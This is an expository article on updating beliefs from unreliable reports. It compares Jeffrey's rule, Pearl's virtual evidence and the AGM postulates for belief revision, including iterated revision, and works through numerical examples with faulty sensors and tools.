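# Jeffrey conditioning and AGM belief revision for agents that receive unreliable reports

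## Unreliable reports, degrees of belief and accepted beliefs

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when new information arrives. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program, and much of its information comes from sources that can be wrong, such as a thermometer, a database or a witness. Two families of theory deal with such changes. In one, the agent has degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities, which it raises or lowers as evidence comes in. Jeffrey's rule, devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, extends this approach to evidence that leaves the agent unsure. In the other, the agent accepts certain sentences as true, and revision adds a new sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. The standard version is the AGM theory, which requires the agent to believe the new sentence at once and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter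 Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

Everyday beliefs can be described either as degrees of belief or as accepted beliefs. Most people are confident that their car is where they parked it, but if pressed they would admit a small chance that someone has stolen or towed it. When asked where the car is, they just name the place. In *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, the computer scientist Delgrande uses this example to ask how the degree of belief and the accepted belief fit together when the evidence itself is uncertain.

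### A report and its content

A smoke alarm can sound when there is no fire. The sounding is a report, which is an event in which a sensor, tool or informant indicates that a claim is true. Here the claim is that there is a fire. An agent that hears the alarm learns for certain that it sounded, but still has to work out how likely a fire is.

Delgrande builds this separation into the notation, with one symbol for the claim and another for the sensor's report of it. Write A for the claim and R for the report that A is true. The reliability of the source, q, is the probability that it reports correctly:

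P(R | A) = q  and  P(R | not A) = 1 − q

The vertical bar means "given". Delgrande assumes that the agent knows q, that q is above one half, that the world does not change while reports come in, and that the observations are independent. Taking q to be the same for true and false claims is a further simplification, and it does not hold for many real instruments. Smoke alarms, for example, are designed to favor false alarms over missed fires because a missed fire is worse.

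The separation matters even when the source never lies. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a, who does not know which two, asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a conditions only on the fact that b will die, then a and c are equally likely to be the survivor, and a's chance of death falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had named c, and prisoner a already knew that at least one of b and c would die.

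The solution is to reason from the event that the jailer *named* b. Suppose the jailer tosses a fair coin whenever he could name either man. Then "a survives and the jailer names b" has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, while "c survives and the jailer names b" has probability 1/3. The jailer therefore names b with probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and given that he does, the probability that a survives is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, the same as before. The answer depends on how the jailer chooses whom to name. If he avoids naming c whenever he can, and a hears him name c, then b must be the survivor.

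So an agent needs to know how the source behaves in each circumstance, and Grünwald and Halpern concede that agents often lack this knowledge. For a tool that only reports "true" or "false", the single number q is enough to describe that behavior.

### Possible worlds and conditioning

Both families of theory describe the agent's uncertainty with possible worlds. A possible world, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, completely specifies the features that matter in the context and nothing else. Someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna needs one world per candidate and can ignore whether the candidates are left-handed. Three separate yes-or-no questions make eight worlds. A claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true.

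An agent with degrees of belief spreads a total probability of 1 over the worlds, and the probability of a claim is the sum over the worlds in its set. The probabilities before a piece of evidence are the prior, those after it the posterior. The standard way to get from one to the other is conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into simple steps: set every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1. Possibilities that survive keep their proportions. If one was twice as probable as another before, it still is. As a formula, for a claim A and evidence E,

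P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

Now for the example that the later sections reuse. A tool reports that a claim is true. The agent's prior probability for the claim is 0.1, and the tool's reliability is 0.8. Because the report is an event distinct from the claim, there are four possibilities to keep track of:

| | Tool reports "true" | Tool reports "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
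| Claim is false | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The tool reports "true", which rules out the middle column of figures. The agent rescales the remaining figures, so its probability that the claim is true becomes 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. If the agent had conditioned on the claim instead of on the report, it would have ruled out the "Claim is false" row and become certain that the claim is true.

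The tool's reliability, 0.8, is the probability of the report given the claim. The agent wants the probability of the claim given the report, and people often mistake one for the other. In a thousand cases like this one, the tool would report "true" correctly about 80 times and wrongly about 180 times, because false claims are so much more common. The two probabilities are equal when the prior is one half. In a worked example by Delgrande, one observation of reliability 0.8 raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.8. Such cases may be partly why the two are so easy to confuse.

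### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a report is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the tool that is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Bayes' theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, then takes this form:

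new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and 4 / (4 + 9) is again about 0.31. A report of "false" has the ratio 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, which would make the odds 1 to 36 and the probability just under 0.03.

Odds also separate the agent's prior from the tool's likelihood ratio, which the posterior combines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree about how strongly it predicts the data, and scientists often design experiments so that they will. For example, if two agents start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the tool's report raises them to 0.8 and 0.31 respectively, but it multiplies each agent's odds by 4.

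If a source is not equally reliable on true and false claims, the likelihood ratio can still be used, with two numbers in place of q. Doctors call them sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). If the tool in the example still caught 80% of true claims but wrongly passed only 5% of false ones, its ratio would be 16, and a single positive report would raise the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.64. When a claim starts out improbable, its probability after a positive report depends mainly on the false-alarm rate.

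A report about one claim usually changes the probabilities of other claims too. In Delgrande's version of the update, the agent multiplies the probability of every world in which the reported claim is true by the source's reliability, q, and that of every other world by 1 − q, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Worlds that agree on the reported claim keep their probabilities in the same proportions. The probability of any other claim therefore rises or falls according to how it is divided between worlds where the reported claim is true and worlds where it is false. Jeffrey's rule preserves the same proportions, but it starts from a new probability for the reported claim, whereas Delgrande's update starts from the source's reliability.

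### Belief sets and the acceptance threshold

The driver believes that the car is in the car park, and nothing described so far amounts to believing the claim in that sense. The AGM theory represents such beliefs with a belief set, which contains all the sentences that the agent accepts as true. The set is closed under logic, meaning that it also contains whatever follows from its sentences. No real agent sees every consequence of its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi takes the belief set to contain what the agent is committed to believing, which is more than it has thought of. An agent can accept a claim, accept its negation, or accept neither and suspend judgment.

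One proposal equates accepting a proposition with giving it probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the problems with this proposal. The most serious one for an agent with unreliable sources is that conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so once the agent accepted something, no later evidence that it had thought possible could dislodge the belief. A natural alternative is for the agent to accept any proposition whose probability is at least some threshold c, between one half and 1. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke, but they disagree about the value of c and whether it should vary with context. The running example uses 0.95, which is fairly strict.

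Accepting every proposition whose probability reaches a fixed threshold leads to the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has twenty tickets and one winner. Each ticket loses with probability 0.95, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 accepts that each ticket will lose. Since its belief set is closed under logic, it must also accept that all of them will lose, which contradicts its knowledge that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction for any threshold below 1.

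Delgrande avoids the contradiction by applying the threshold c to a set of worlds. The agent adds worlds to the set from most to least probable, adding equally probable worlds together, until their total probability reaches c. It accepts exactly what is true in every world in the set. In the lottery, the twenty worlds are equally probable, so the set includes all of them, and the agent accepts that some ticket will win while suspending judgment on each one. The agent can therefore fail to accept a claim whose own probability reaches c.

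The threshold c and the reliability q are both numbers between one half and 1 here, but q measures how reliable the source is, while c reflects how much risk of error the agent will tolerate before it treats something as true.

Only two worlds matter in the example, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, so the plain threshold and Delgrande's version agree. Before the report, the claim has probability 0.9 of being false. This is below the acceptance threshold of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1), so the agent suspends judgment. After the report, the claim has probability 0.31 of being true and 0.69 of being false. The agent's confidence in the claim has roughly tripled, but it still suspends judgment and its belief set has not changed.

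An agent might want accepted beliefs as well as probabilities because, as Staffel explains in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, planning is easier when the agent can treat likely claims as settled and ignore small chances of error. It might also want them for assertion, since people who act together need definite claims to offer one another as reasons. In *Belief*, MacFarlane (2023) gives yes-or-no belief the role of supplying these claims.

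Jeffrey doubted that accepted beliefs added anything useful to degrees of belief, and an agent with only accepted beliefs would choose badly. MacFarlane imagines a man, Sam, who is 99% sure that he can cross a narrow board to reach his lunch without falling. Getting lunch is worth 1 to him, while going without it and falling into a shallow ditch are each worth −1. Crossing the ditch has an expected value of 0.98, so he should go. If the board spans a chasm, where a fall is worth −1000, crossing has an expected value of −9.01, so he should stay put. In both cases Sam believes that the board will get him across, and only the probability, weighed against the stakes, explains why he should cross the ditch but not the chasm. An agent that accepts a claim based on a few tool reports would do well to keep the claim's probability too.

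An agent in this position still faces three questions. The first is how one report should change its beliefs. Bayes' theorem gives the claim in the example a probability of 0.31, far too low for acceptance, whereas an agent that revises by the claim itself under the AGM theory must believe it immediately. The second is how the agent should respond to many reports that agree but may all suffer from the same fault. The third is what the answers imply when the source is a language model, a program trained to produce text, and the claim is about the model itself, for instance that it knows some fact or would refuse some request. To use the arithmetic above, a listener would need a value of q for the model's reports about itself, which has to come from experiment.

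## Jeffrey's rule and likelihood-based updating on an uncertain report

Conditioning works when the agent has become certain of something, such as that an alarm sounded, but some observations provide nothing so definite. In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and thinks it is probably green but possibly blue. The observer cannot state any fact about how the cloth looked that would justify exactly this much confidence. Jeffrey therefore took the shift in confidence itself as the input and worked out what else should change.

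### Jeffrey's rule and rigidity

Suppose that an observation changes the probability of a claim A to p. Write P for the agent's probabilities before the observation and P′ for those after it. Jeffrey's rule gives any other claim B the new probability

P′(B) = p × P(B | A) + (1 − p) × P(B | not A)

The rule extends to a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as "green", "blue" and "some other color". The possibilities are the cells of the partition. If the observation gives the cells E₁ to Eₙ the new probabilities p₁ to pₙ, which add up to 1, then

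P′(B) = p₁ × P(B | E₁) + … + pₙ × P(B | Eₙ)

If one cell gets probability 1, this is just conditioning on that cell.

Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, works through an example by Joseph Halpern. An object is red, blue or green with probability 1/5 each, and yellow with probability 2/5. After glimpsing the object in a dim room, the agent thinks it is probably one of the darker colors, and gives "green or blue" a probability of 0.7 and "red or yellow" 0.3. Green and blue were equally probable, so they get 0.35 each. Yellow was twice as probable as red, so it gets 0.2 and red gets 0.1.

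The glimpse changed the probabilities of the cells but not the proportions inside each cell. This is the rigidity condition: P′(B | Eᵢ) = P(B | Eᵢ) for every claim B and every cell Eᵢ. By the laws of probability, the new probability of B is the sum of P′(B | Eᵢ) × P′(Eᵢ) over the cells. The observation supplies only the second factor in each product, so Jeffrey's rule relies on rigidity to take the first from the agent's old probabilities. The result is also the smallest change that fits the input by one standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Munk, Mead and Wood (2023) note in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* that, of all the distributions with the required cell probabilities, Jeffrey's is the closest to the old one by this measure.

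Rigidity can fail. Suppose someone glimpses a hat that looks red and dirty, and wants to know whether it will sell. If they apply the rule only to "red" and "not red", they keep their old probability that the hat will sell given that it is red, although the dirt is a reason to lower it. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* uses the dirty red hat to describe Jeffrey's remedy, which is to build the cells from combinations: red and dirty, red and clean, not red and dirty, and not red and clean. The observer then has to supply a new probability for each of the four.

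*Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence* (Zhao and Osherson, 2010) tested whether people's judgments satisfy rigidity. In the first experiment, participants estimated probabilities in Jeffrey's candlelight example. The second used two further scenarios, one where rigidity seems justified and one where it does not. The estimates roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle.

### Virtual evidence and the conversion between the two methods

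The method of virtual evidence, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a different input, the agent's judgment of how much more probable its observation would be if one cell were true than if another were. The agent treats the observation as an event, even if it cannot describe that event. In an example from *The Value of Uncertain Evidence*, Ann has read a review of her thesis but is not certain whether its verdict was that the thesis is good. She can still judge how much more likely such a verdict would be if the thesis were good than if it were not.

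With two cells, the agent multiplies its old odds by this likelihood ratio. With more than two, it multiplies each cell's probability by that cell's likelihood and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Delgrande's update for a source of reliability q is virtual evidence with the ratio q / (1 − q).

Virtual evidence also satisfies rigidity, since it multiplies the probability of every world in a cell by the same number. The two methods therefore differ only in how the input determines the new probabilities of the cells. If the agent in the dim room enters 0.7 and 0.3 as likelihoods, the probability of "green or blue" rises from 0.4 to 0.61, compared with 0.7 under Jeffrey's rule.

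Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyzed the two methods together, and Jacobs restates their conversions. Dividing each cell's new probability by its old one converts a Jeffrey input into virtual evidence, with the quotients used as likelihoods. In the dim room these are 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, a ratio of 3.5. For the reverse conversion, applying Bayes' theorem to the cells gives the new probabilities to use in Jeffrey's rule. If no cell starts at probability 0, either method can reproduce any change the other makes.

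Both conversions use the prior, however, so the same input can mean different things to agents with different priors. According to Chan and Darwiche, Jeffrey's input describes the effect of the evidence on the agent's beliefs, which depends on both the strength of the evidence and the agent's prior beliefs, while Pearl's input describes only the strength. Goldszmidt and Pearl call these inputs "all things considered" and "nothing else considered" respectively, and Jacobs repeats the labels.

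### Two readings of "80% reliable"

The tool in the running example has a reliability of 0.8, and the claim starts at a probability of 0.1. The tool reports "true" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a report of "true" has a likelihood ratio of 4. A designer who takes the tool's reliability as the claim's new probability, and so uses a Jeffrey input of 0.8, overstates this evidence. That input moves the odds from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 1, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 36, nine times the correct value. If a tool reports "true" for 80% of true claims, a ratio of 36 is justified only if it also reports "true" for about 2% of false ones.

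The methods diverge further when a second report arrives:

| | New probability as input | Likelihood ratio as input |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After one report of "true" | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| After a second report of "true" | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| If the second report is "false" instead | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, a second input of 0.8 changes nothing because the claim already has that probability. Repeating a Jeffrey input never has any effect. In the right-hand column, the second report counts as much as the first, and a report of "false" exactly cancels a report of "true". Jeffrey's rule can match the right-hand column if the agent enters 0.31 after the first report and 0.64 after the second, but the agent must first calculate those numbers using Bayes' theorem.

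The two readings of a single report agree when the prior is one half, so a designer who tests an agent only on claims with that prior, using one report per claim, would not notice the mistake.

The mistake is harder to spot when the uncertainty concerns the reading of an instrument. Jacobs describes a test for a disease that 1% of people have. The test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who do not. Someone looks at the result in the dark and is "80% certain" that it is positive. The probability of disease would be about 15% if the result were definitely positive and about 0.1% if it were definitely negative. Weighting these figures by 0.8 and 0.2, as Jeffrey's rule does, gives 12%, whereas virtual evidence gives 3%.

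The two answers differ because the methods assign different probabilities to a positive result. Before anyone looks, that probability is about 6%, because the disease is rare and false alarms are uncommon. Jeffrey's rule sets it to 80%. Virtual evidence treats the glimpse as a report with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises it only to about 20%. Jeffrey's answer of 12% is right if the observer's "80% certain" already accounts for how rare positive results are, while the virtual-evidence answer of 3% is right if it describes how well the observer can see in the dark.

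The disagreement is even larger for a similar sentence about a burglar alarm. In his textbook, David Barber asks how probable a burglary is if we are 70% sure we heard the alarm. Burglaries have a prior probability of 1%, and the alarm almost never sounds without a cause. Jacobs reports that Barber uses Jeffrey's rule and gets 69%, and that virtual evidence gives 2%.

### Repeated looks and the order of reports

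If an agent enters two Jeffrey inputs for the same partition, the later one replaces the earlier one. An input of 0.8 followed by one of 0.3 leaves the claim's probability at 0.3, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.8. Likelihood-ratio updates commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, because each one multiplies the odds.

Because Jeffrey's rule lets later evidence overwrite earlier evidence, it can hide an error in the agent's model of its sources. The 2022 version of *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* considers two pieces of evidence that cannot both be right. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent adopts the belief that the later piece supports. Under virtual evidence, the pair has probability zero, so the agent can tell that something in its model is wrong.

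Inputs about different claims can also conflict when the claims are related, so that their order affects the result. Jacobs takes an example from Dietrich, List and Bradley in which an employer, deciding whether to hire Bob, thinks it 50% likely that he is competent. Learning that Bob has relevant experience would raise this to 4/5, because competence and experience usually go together. The poor English in his application letter makes the employer lower the probability to 1/8. The letter then reveals that he does have experience, which raises the probability to 4/11, or about 0.36. In the reverse order, the experience raises the probability to 4/5, and if the employer then enters 1/8 for the poor English, it ends at 1/8.

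The error is entering 1/8 both times. The employer chose 1/8 in response to poor English from someone who was 50% likely to be competent, which lowered the odds of competence from 1:1 to 1:7. The employer therefore treated poor English as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/7. Bob's experience gives odds of 4:1, and multiplying them by 1/7 gives 4:7, which is again a probability of 4/11.

In 1978, Hartry Field proposed rewriting Jeffrey's rule to take an input of this kind. His input is a number α, and the rule multiplies the claim's odds by e to the power 2α, so the tool's ratio of 4 corresponds to an α of about 0.69. Inputs in this form commute. Field also thought that sensory stimulation determines α, whatever the observer already believes. This would remove a difficulty for Jeffrey's original version. As *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* states, an experience cannot by itself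 fix the new probability of a claim, because the new probability should depend on the old one.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that if the stimulation alone fixes α, then looking again at the same thing in the same light must have the same effect as the first look. Each look multiplies the odds again, so enough looks make the observer nearly certain from one poor view. Similarly, if a software agent read the same stored report ten times and multiplied the odds by 4 each time, the probability of a claim would rise from 0.1 to above 0.9999.

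Carl Wagner kept Field's arithmetic but dropped the claim about stimulation. He proved in 2002 that Jeffrey shifts commute when the agent represents what it learns each time by the ratio of new odds to old, and uses the same ratios in either order. A second look that teaches the agent nothing gets a ratio of 1. This answers Garber, but the agent must decide how much of each report is new. Likelihood ratios multiply correctly only when the reports are independent given whether the claim is true. In the table above, the Jeffrey input of 0.8 avoided double counting only because the second report had no effect.

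With several reports, the agent also needs to know whether they concern the same case. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) compares the probability that each approach gives to a collection of evidence. Pearl's approach evaluates all the items against one shared draw from the prior, and Jeffrey's evaluates each item against a separate draw. The shared draw is appropriate for repeated reports about a single claim. In the running example, it gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.1 that the tool reports "true" twice. Separate draws, which are appropriate for one report each on two unrelated claims, give 0.26², or about 0.07.

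### Learning later that the sensor was faulty

Suppose the agent raises its probability for a claim after a report and then learns that the tool was broken. The probability should fall back. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule does not allow this, and presented the problem as a dilemma between commutativity and holism, the view that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs, such as whether the lighting is normal. If the inputs are new probabilities, background beliefs can influence them, but the order of the inputs matters. With Field's inputs, the order does not matter, but the experience supports the claim equally strongly whatever the agent believes about the lighting. Weisberg attributed both problems to rigidity.

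Let A be the claim and F the hypothesis that the tool is stuck and reports "true" whatever the facts. Before the report, F and A are independent, so P(F | A) and P(F | not A) both equal P(F). The agent then applies Jeffrey's rule to A and its negation. By rigidity, both conditional probabilities are unchanged, so F and A are still independent. When the agent later becomes certain of F, the probability of A therefore stays the same. *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber 2014) discusses a version in which Sophia looks at a sock and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. She then learns that the lighting makes every sock look red. Her probability ought to return to 0.1, but the rule leaves it at 0.9. Miller (2016) attributes the same complaint to Jim Pryor.

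An agent that conditions on the report as an event avoids the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool is stuck, that a working tool has a reliability of 0.8, and that the fault has nothing to do with the claim. The tool reports "true":

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true, tool working | 0.090 | 0.216 |
| Claim true, tool stuck | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Claim false, tool working | 0.810 | 0.485 |
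| Claim false, tool stuck | 0.090 | 0.269 |

The probability of the claim rises from 0.1 to about 0.25. The probability of a fault also rises, from 0.1 to about 0.3, because a stuck tool was more likely than a working one to report "true". If the agent then learns that the tool was stuck, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability of the claim returns to exactly 0.1. An agent that had reached 0.25 by applying Jeffrey's rule to the claim alone would stay there.

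Huber uses this comparison to defend Jeffrey's rule. When Sophia's input consists only of new probabilities for "red" and "not red", she has no information about what caused the shift. For all she knows, it came from testimony or a lapse of reason, so news about the lighting gives her no grounds to undo it. The example seems paradoxical because the reader knows that she was looking at a sock, which the formal model leaves out. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, likewise replies that Weisberg applies the rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails.

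*Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* proposes the same repair Jeffrey used for the dirty hat, with cells that combine the claim with its possible defeater, like the four rows of the table. Rigidity still holds for each row, but the new probabilities of the rows can make the claim and the fault dependent on each other. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that someone has to supply the four new probabilities before the rule can be applied, so most of the reasoning about the fault happens outside the rule.

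In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, Gallow proposes replacing the orthodox rules with one that lets the evidence an experience provides depend on the background theory. Suppose a woman sees what looks like a red cube. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the color. She conditions separately under each theory and weights the results by the theories' prior probabilities. If she starts with a probability of 0.9 that the lighting is normal and 0.5 that the cube is red, her new probability that it is red is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If she then discovers the trick lighting, that probability returns to 0.5.

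This first version of Gallow's rule never changes the probabilities of the background theories, so it cannot produce the rise from 0.1 to 0.3 in the chance of a stuck tool. Gallow then adds a factor for how strongly the evidence supports each theory. Huber and *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* argue that the result is Jeffrey's rule applied to combined cells, and Huber writes out the cells and weights for each version.

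Gallow's objection to conditioning on appearances is harder to dismiss. The woman could condition on "the cube looks red", but she might later learn that someone had given her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things look. Conditioning on "the cube seems to look red" is open to the same objection. The problem is easier for a program that stores its tool reports than for a person remembering a color, because the program can list the faults that might have produced a report and recalculate if it discovers one of them. But its log can also be corrupted, and neither rule will undo a belief because of a fault that the agent never connected with the report.

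### Choosing between the two inputs

Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and virtual evidence as improvement. Under Jeffrey's rule, an agent adjusts to a new state of affairs that replaces its own prediction, while under virtual evidence it adds information to what it has. Jacobs concedes that this guidance is vague, but it fits some clear cases. He cites Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel's multi-agent system, which calls for Jeffrey's rule because an agent must replace its own probability for a shared variable with the one another agent communicates. A reading from a noisy sensor calls for virtual evidence.

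Munk and colleagues offer a more usable test, which takes the statement of uncertainty literally. If the statement gives a probability distribution for the quantity of interest in light of outside evidence, they recommend Jeffrey's rule. If it describes how probable the evidence would be under each possible value, they recommend virtual evidence. In one of their examples, a student times a ball falling one meter and reads 0.43 seconds off a stopwatch, with an error of 0.025 seconds. The student may press the button early or late, so the error describes how the reading scatters around the true time, and virtual evidence is correct. By this test, a reliability q is also an input for virtual evidence, because it is the probability of a report given the facts.

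The choice of method matters most when the evidence is weak compared with what the agent already knows. Munk and colleagues compared the methods on a quantity with a bell-shaped prior. The methods gave very different answers when the uncertainty of the observation was nearly as large as the agent's prior uncertainty about what it would observe, and indistinguishable answers when it was about a tenth as large.

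They also prove that some Jeffrey inputs cannot come from any source that fits the agent's own model. The careless reading of the tool is one example. Suppose every report of "true" moved the claim's probability to 0.8 and every report of "false" moved it to 0.2. The agent's prior must equal the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely the agent is to reach each one. A weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2 cannot be lower than 0.2, but the prior is 0.1. Before seeing any report, an agent that reads the tool this way already expects its confidence to rise.

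When a source reports a probability, the agent has to find out what prior and evidence produced it. Suppose that a classifier (a program that sorts claims into true and false) gives the claim a probability of 0.8, and that its probabilities are accurate for the data on which it was trained. If half the claims in those data were true, the classifier's prior odds were even, so its output reflects a likelihood ratio of 4 and the agent should move from 0.1 to 0.31. If only a tenth were true, the classifier had the same prior as the agent and the likelihood ratio is 36. The agent can then adopt 0.8, provided it has not already used the same evidence.

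## The AGM postulates and the requirement to believe every report

The AGM theory takes a simpler input than Jeffrey's rule or virtual evidence. An agent with belief set K receives a sentence A, with no probability or likelihood attached, and forms a new belief set K * A, called the revision of K by A. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed conditions that a rational revision should meet, and many different ways of revising meet them.

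### The eight postulates

Cn(X) is everything that follows logically from X. K + A is the result of adding A to K and drawing all the consequences, without removing anything. If K already contains "not A", then K + A contains a contradiction and therefore every sentence, since every sentence follows from a contradiction. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is part of", ⊢ means "implies", and ⊥ is a contradiction. A stroke through a symbol negates it. The names in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

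| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | K * A = Cn(K * A) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences |
| 2. Success | A ∈ K * A | The agent believes A after revising by A |
| 3. Inclusion | K * A ⊆ K + A | The agent adds nothing beyond A and what follows from A and K |
| 4. Vacuity | If not A ∉ K, then K + A ⊆ K * A | If A does not conflict with K, the agent gives nothing up |
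| 5. Consistency | If A ⊬ ⊥, then K * A ⊬ ⊥ | The new beliefs are consistent unless A is itself a contradiction |
| 6. Extensionality | If A and B are equivalent, then K * A = K * B | The wording of the input makes no difference |
| 7. Superexpansion | K * (A and B) ⊆ (K * A) + B | Revising by "A and B" yields nothing that revising by A and then adding B would not |
| 8. Subexpansion | If not B ∉ K * A, then (K * A) + B ⊆ K * (A and B) | If B is compatible with K * A, the reverse also holds |

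When A is consistent with the agent's beliefs, inclusion and vacuity require the agent to add A and draw the consequences. So an agent with consistent beliefs that already believes A keeps the same belief set when it revises by A. A second report of an accepted claim changes none of its beliefs, just as repeating a Jeffrey input changes no probabilities.

When A does conflict with K, the agent must give something up to stay consistent, but the postulates leave it a wide choice of what to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they even permit an agent to discard all its old beliefs whenever a new sentence contradicts one of them. For example, such an agent could lose its knowledge of geography after a report that a light bulb has failed.

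### The plausibility order

The beliefs an agent gives up depend on which alternatives it finds most plausible. In 1988 Adam Grove represented this by arranging possible worlds in spheres around the agent's current beliefs. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a simpler version in 1991 for languages with finitely many basic sentences. The agent ranks all the worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed, and the worlds where everything in K is true form the most plausible level. To revise by A, the agent finds the most plausible worlds where A is true and believes exactly what is true in all of them. Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues restate Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*. It says that a revision operator satisfies all eight postulates if and only if, for each belief set, there is such a ranking of worlds that gives the operator's results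 in this way.

Take a circuit with an adder and a multiplier. The agent believes that both work and thinks one fault more plausible than two:

| Level | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | Both work |
| 1 | Only the adder is broken; only the multiplier is broken |
| 2 | Both are broken |

Now the agent revises by "the adder is broken". This is true in two worlds, one at level 1 and one at level 2. The agent picks the one at level 1, where only the adder is broken, so it stops believing that the adder works but still believes that the multiplier does. If it had revised by "at least one part is broken", it would have picked both worlds at level 1. It would then believe that exactly one part is broken and suspend judgment on which.

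A different agent might also believe that both parts work but trust the adder more. It would rank "only the multiplier is broken" as more plausible than "only the adder is broken", so if it were told "at least one part is broken", it would blame the multiplier. Two agents with the same belief set can respond differently to the same sentence. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern conclude that a theory should describe how the ranking changes, since the belief set alone does not determine how the agent will respond to new information.

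### Revising more than once

The eight postulates determine which worlds come out on top after a revision but leave the rest of the new order open. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, objected that this permits "improper responses to sequences of observations", and added four postulates. Each corresponds to a condition on the order:

| | Postulate | Effect on the order of revising by A |
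|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If B implies A, then (K * A) * B = K * B | Worlds where A is true keep their order among themselves |
| DP2 | If B implies not A, then (K * A) * B = K * B | Worlds where A is false keep their order among themselves |
| DP3 | If A ∈ K * B, then A ∈ (K * A) * B | An A-world that was more plausible than a not-A world stays more plausible |
| DP4 | If not A ∉ K * B, then not A ∉ (K * A) * B | An A-world that was at least as plausible as a not-A world stays so |

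DP1 ensures that a vague report makes no difference to what the agent believes once a more specific one has arrived. DP2 ensures the same for a report once the agent has revised by something that contradicts it. DP3 and DP4 ensure that learning A beforehand never makes the agent less inclined to believe A after learning B. Together, the four postulates let the A-worlds become more plausible relative to the others, while the order within each group stays the same. Rigidity in Jeffrey's rule is similar, except that it preserves the exact ratios between probabilities within each group.

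In these four postulates, K must stand for an epistemic state, which includes the order. Friedman and Halpern report a proof by Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann that DP2 contradicts the AGM postulates if K is only a belief set. To see why, suppose Ann has no beliefs about the circuit, while Bob believes only that at least one part works. After both learn that the adder works, their belief sets are identical. Both then learn that the adder is broken. By DP2, each should end up as if they had never learned that it works, so Bob should conclude that the multiplier works and Ann should not. But a rule that depends only on their belief sets would have to give them both the same beliefs.

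The four postulates do not fix how far the A-worlds move. Craig Boutilier's natural revision makes the most plausible A-worlds the most plausible worlds of all and leaves the other worlds in their existing order. In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample, as Friedman and Halpern retell it, an agent sees a strange animal that looks like a bird and, on closer inspection, is red. An expert then says that it is a mammal. Natural revision had moved up only the world with a red bird, so red and non-red mammals are still tied, and the agent stops believing that the animal is red. An agent that had moved every red world ahead of every non-red one would still believe it. Both ways of revising satisfy DP1 to DP4.

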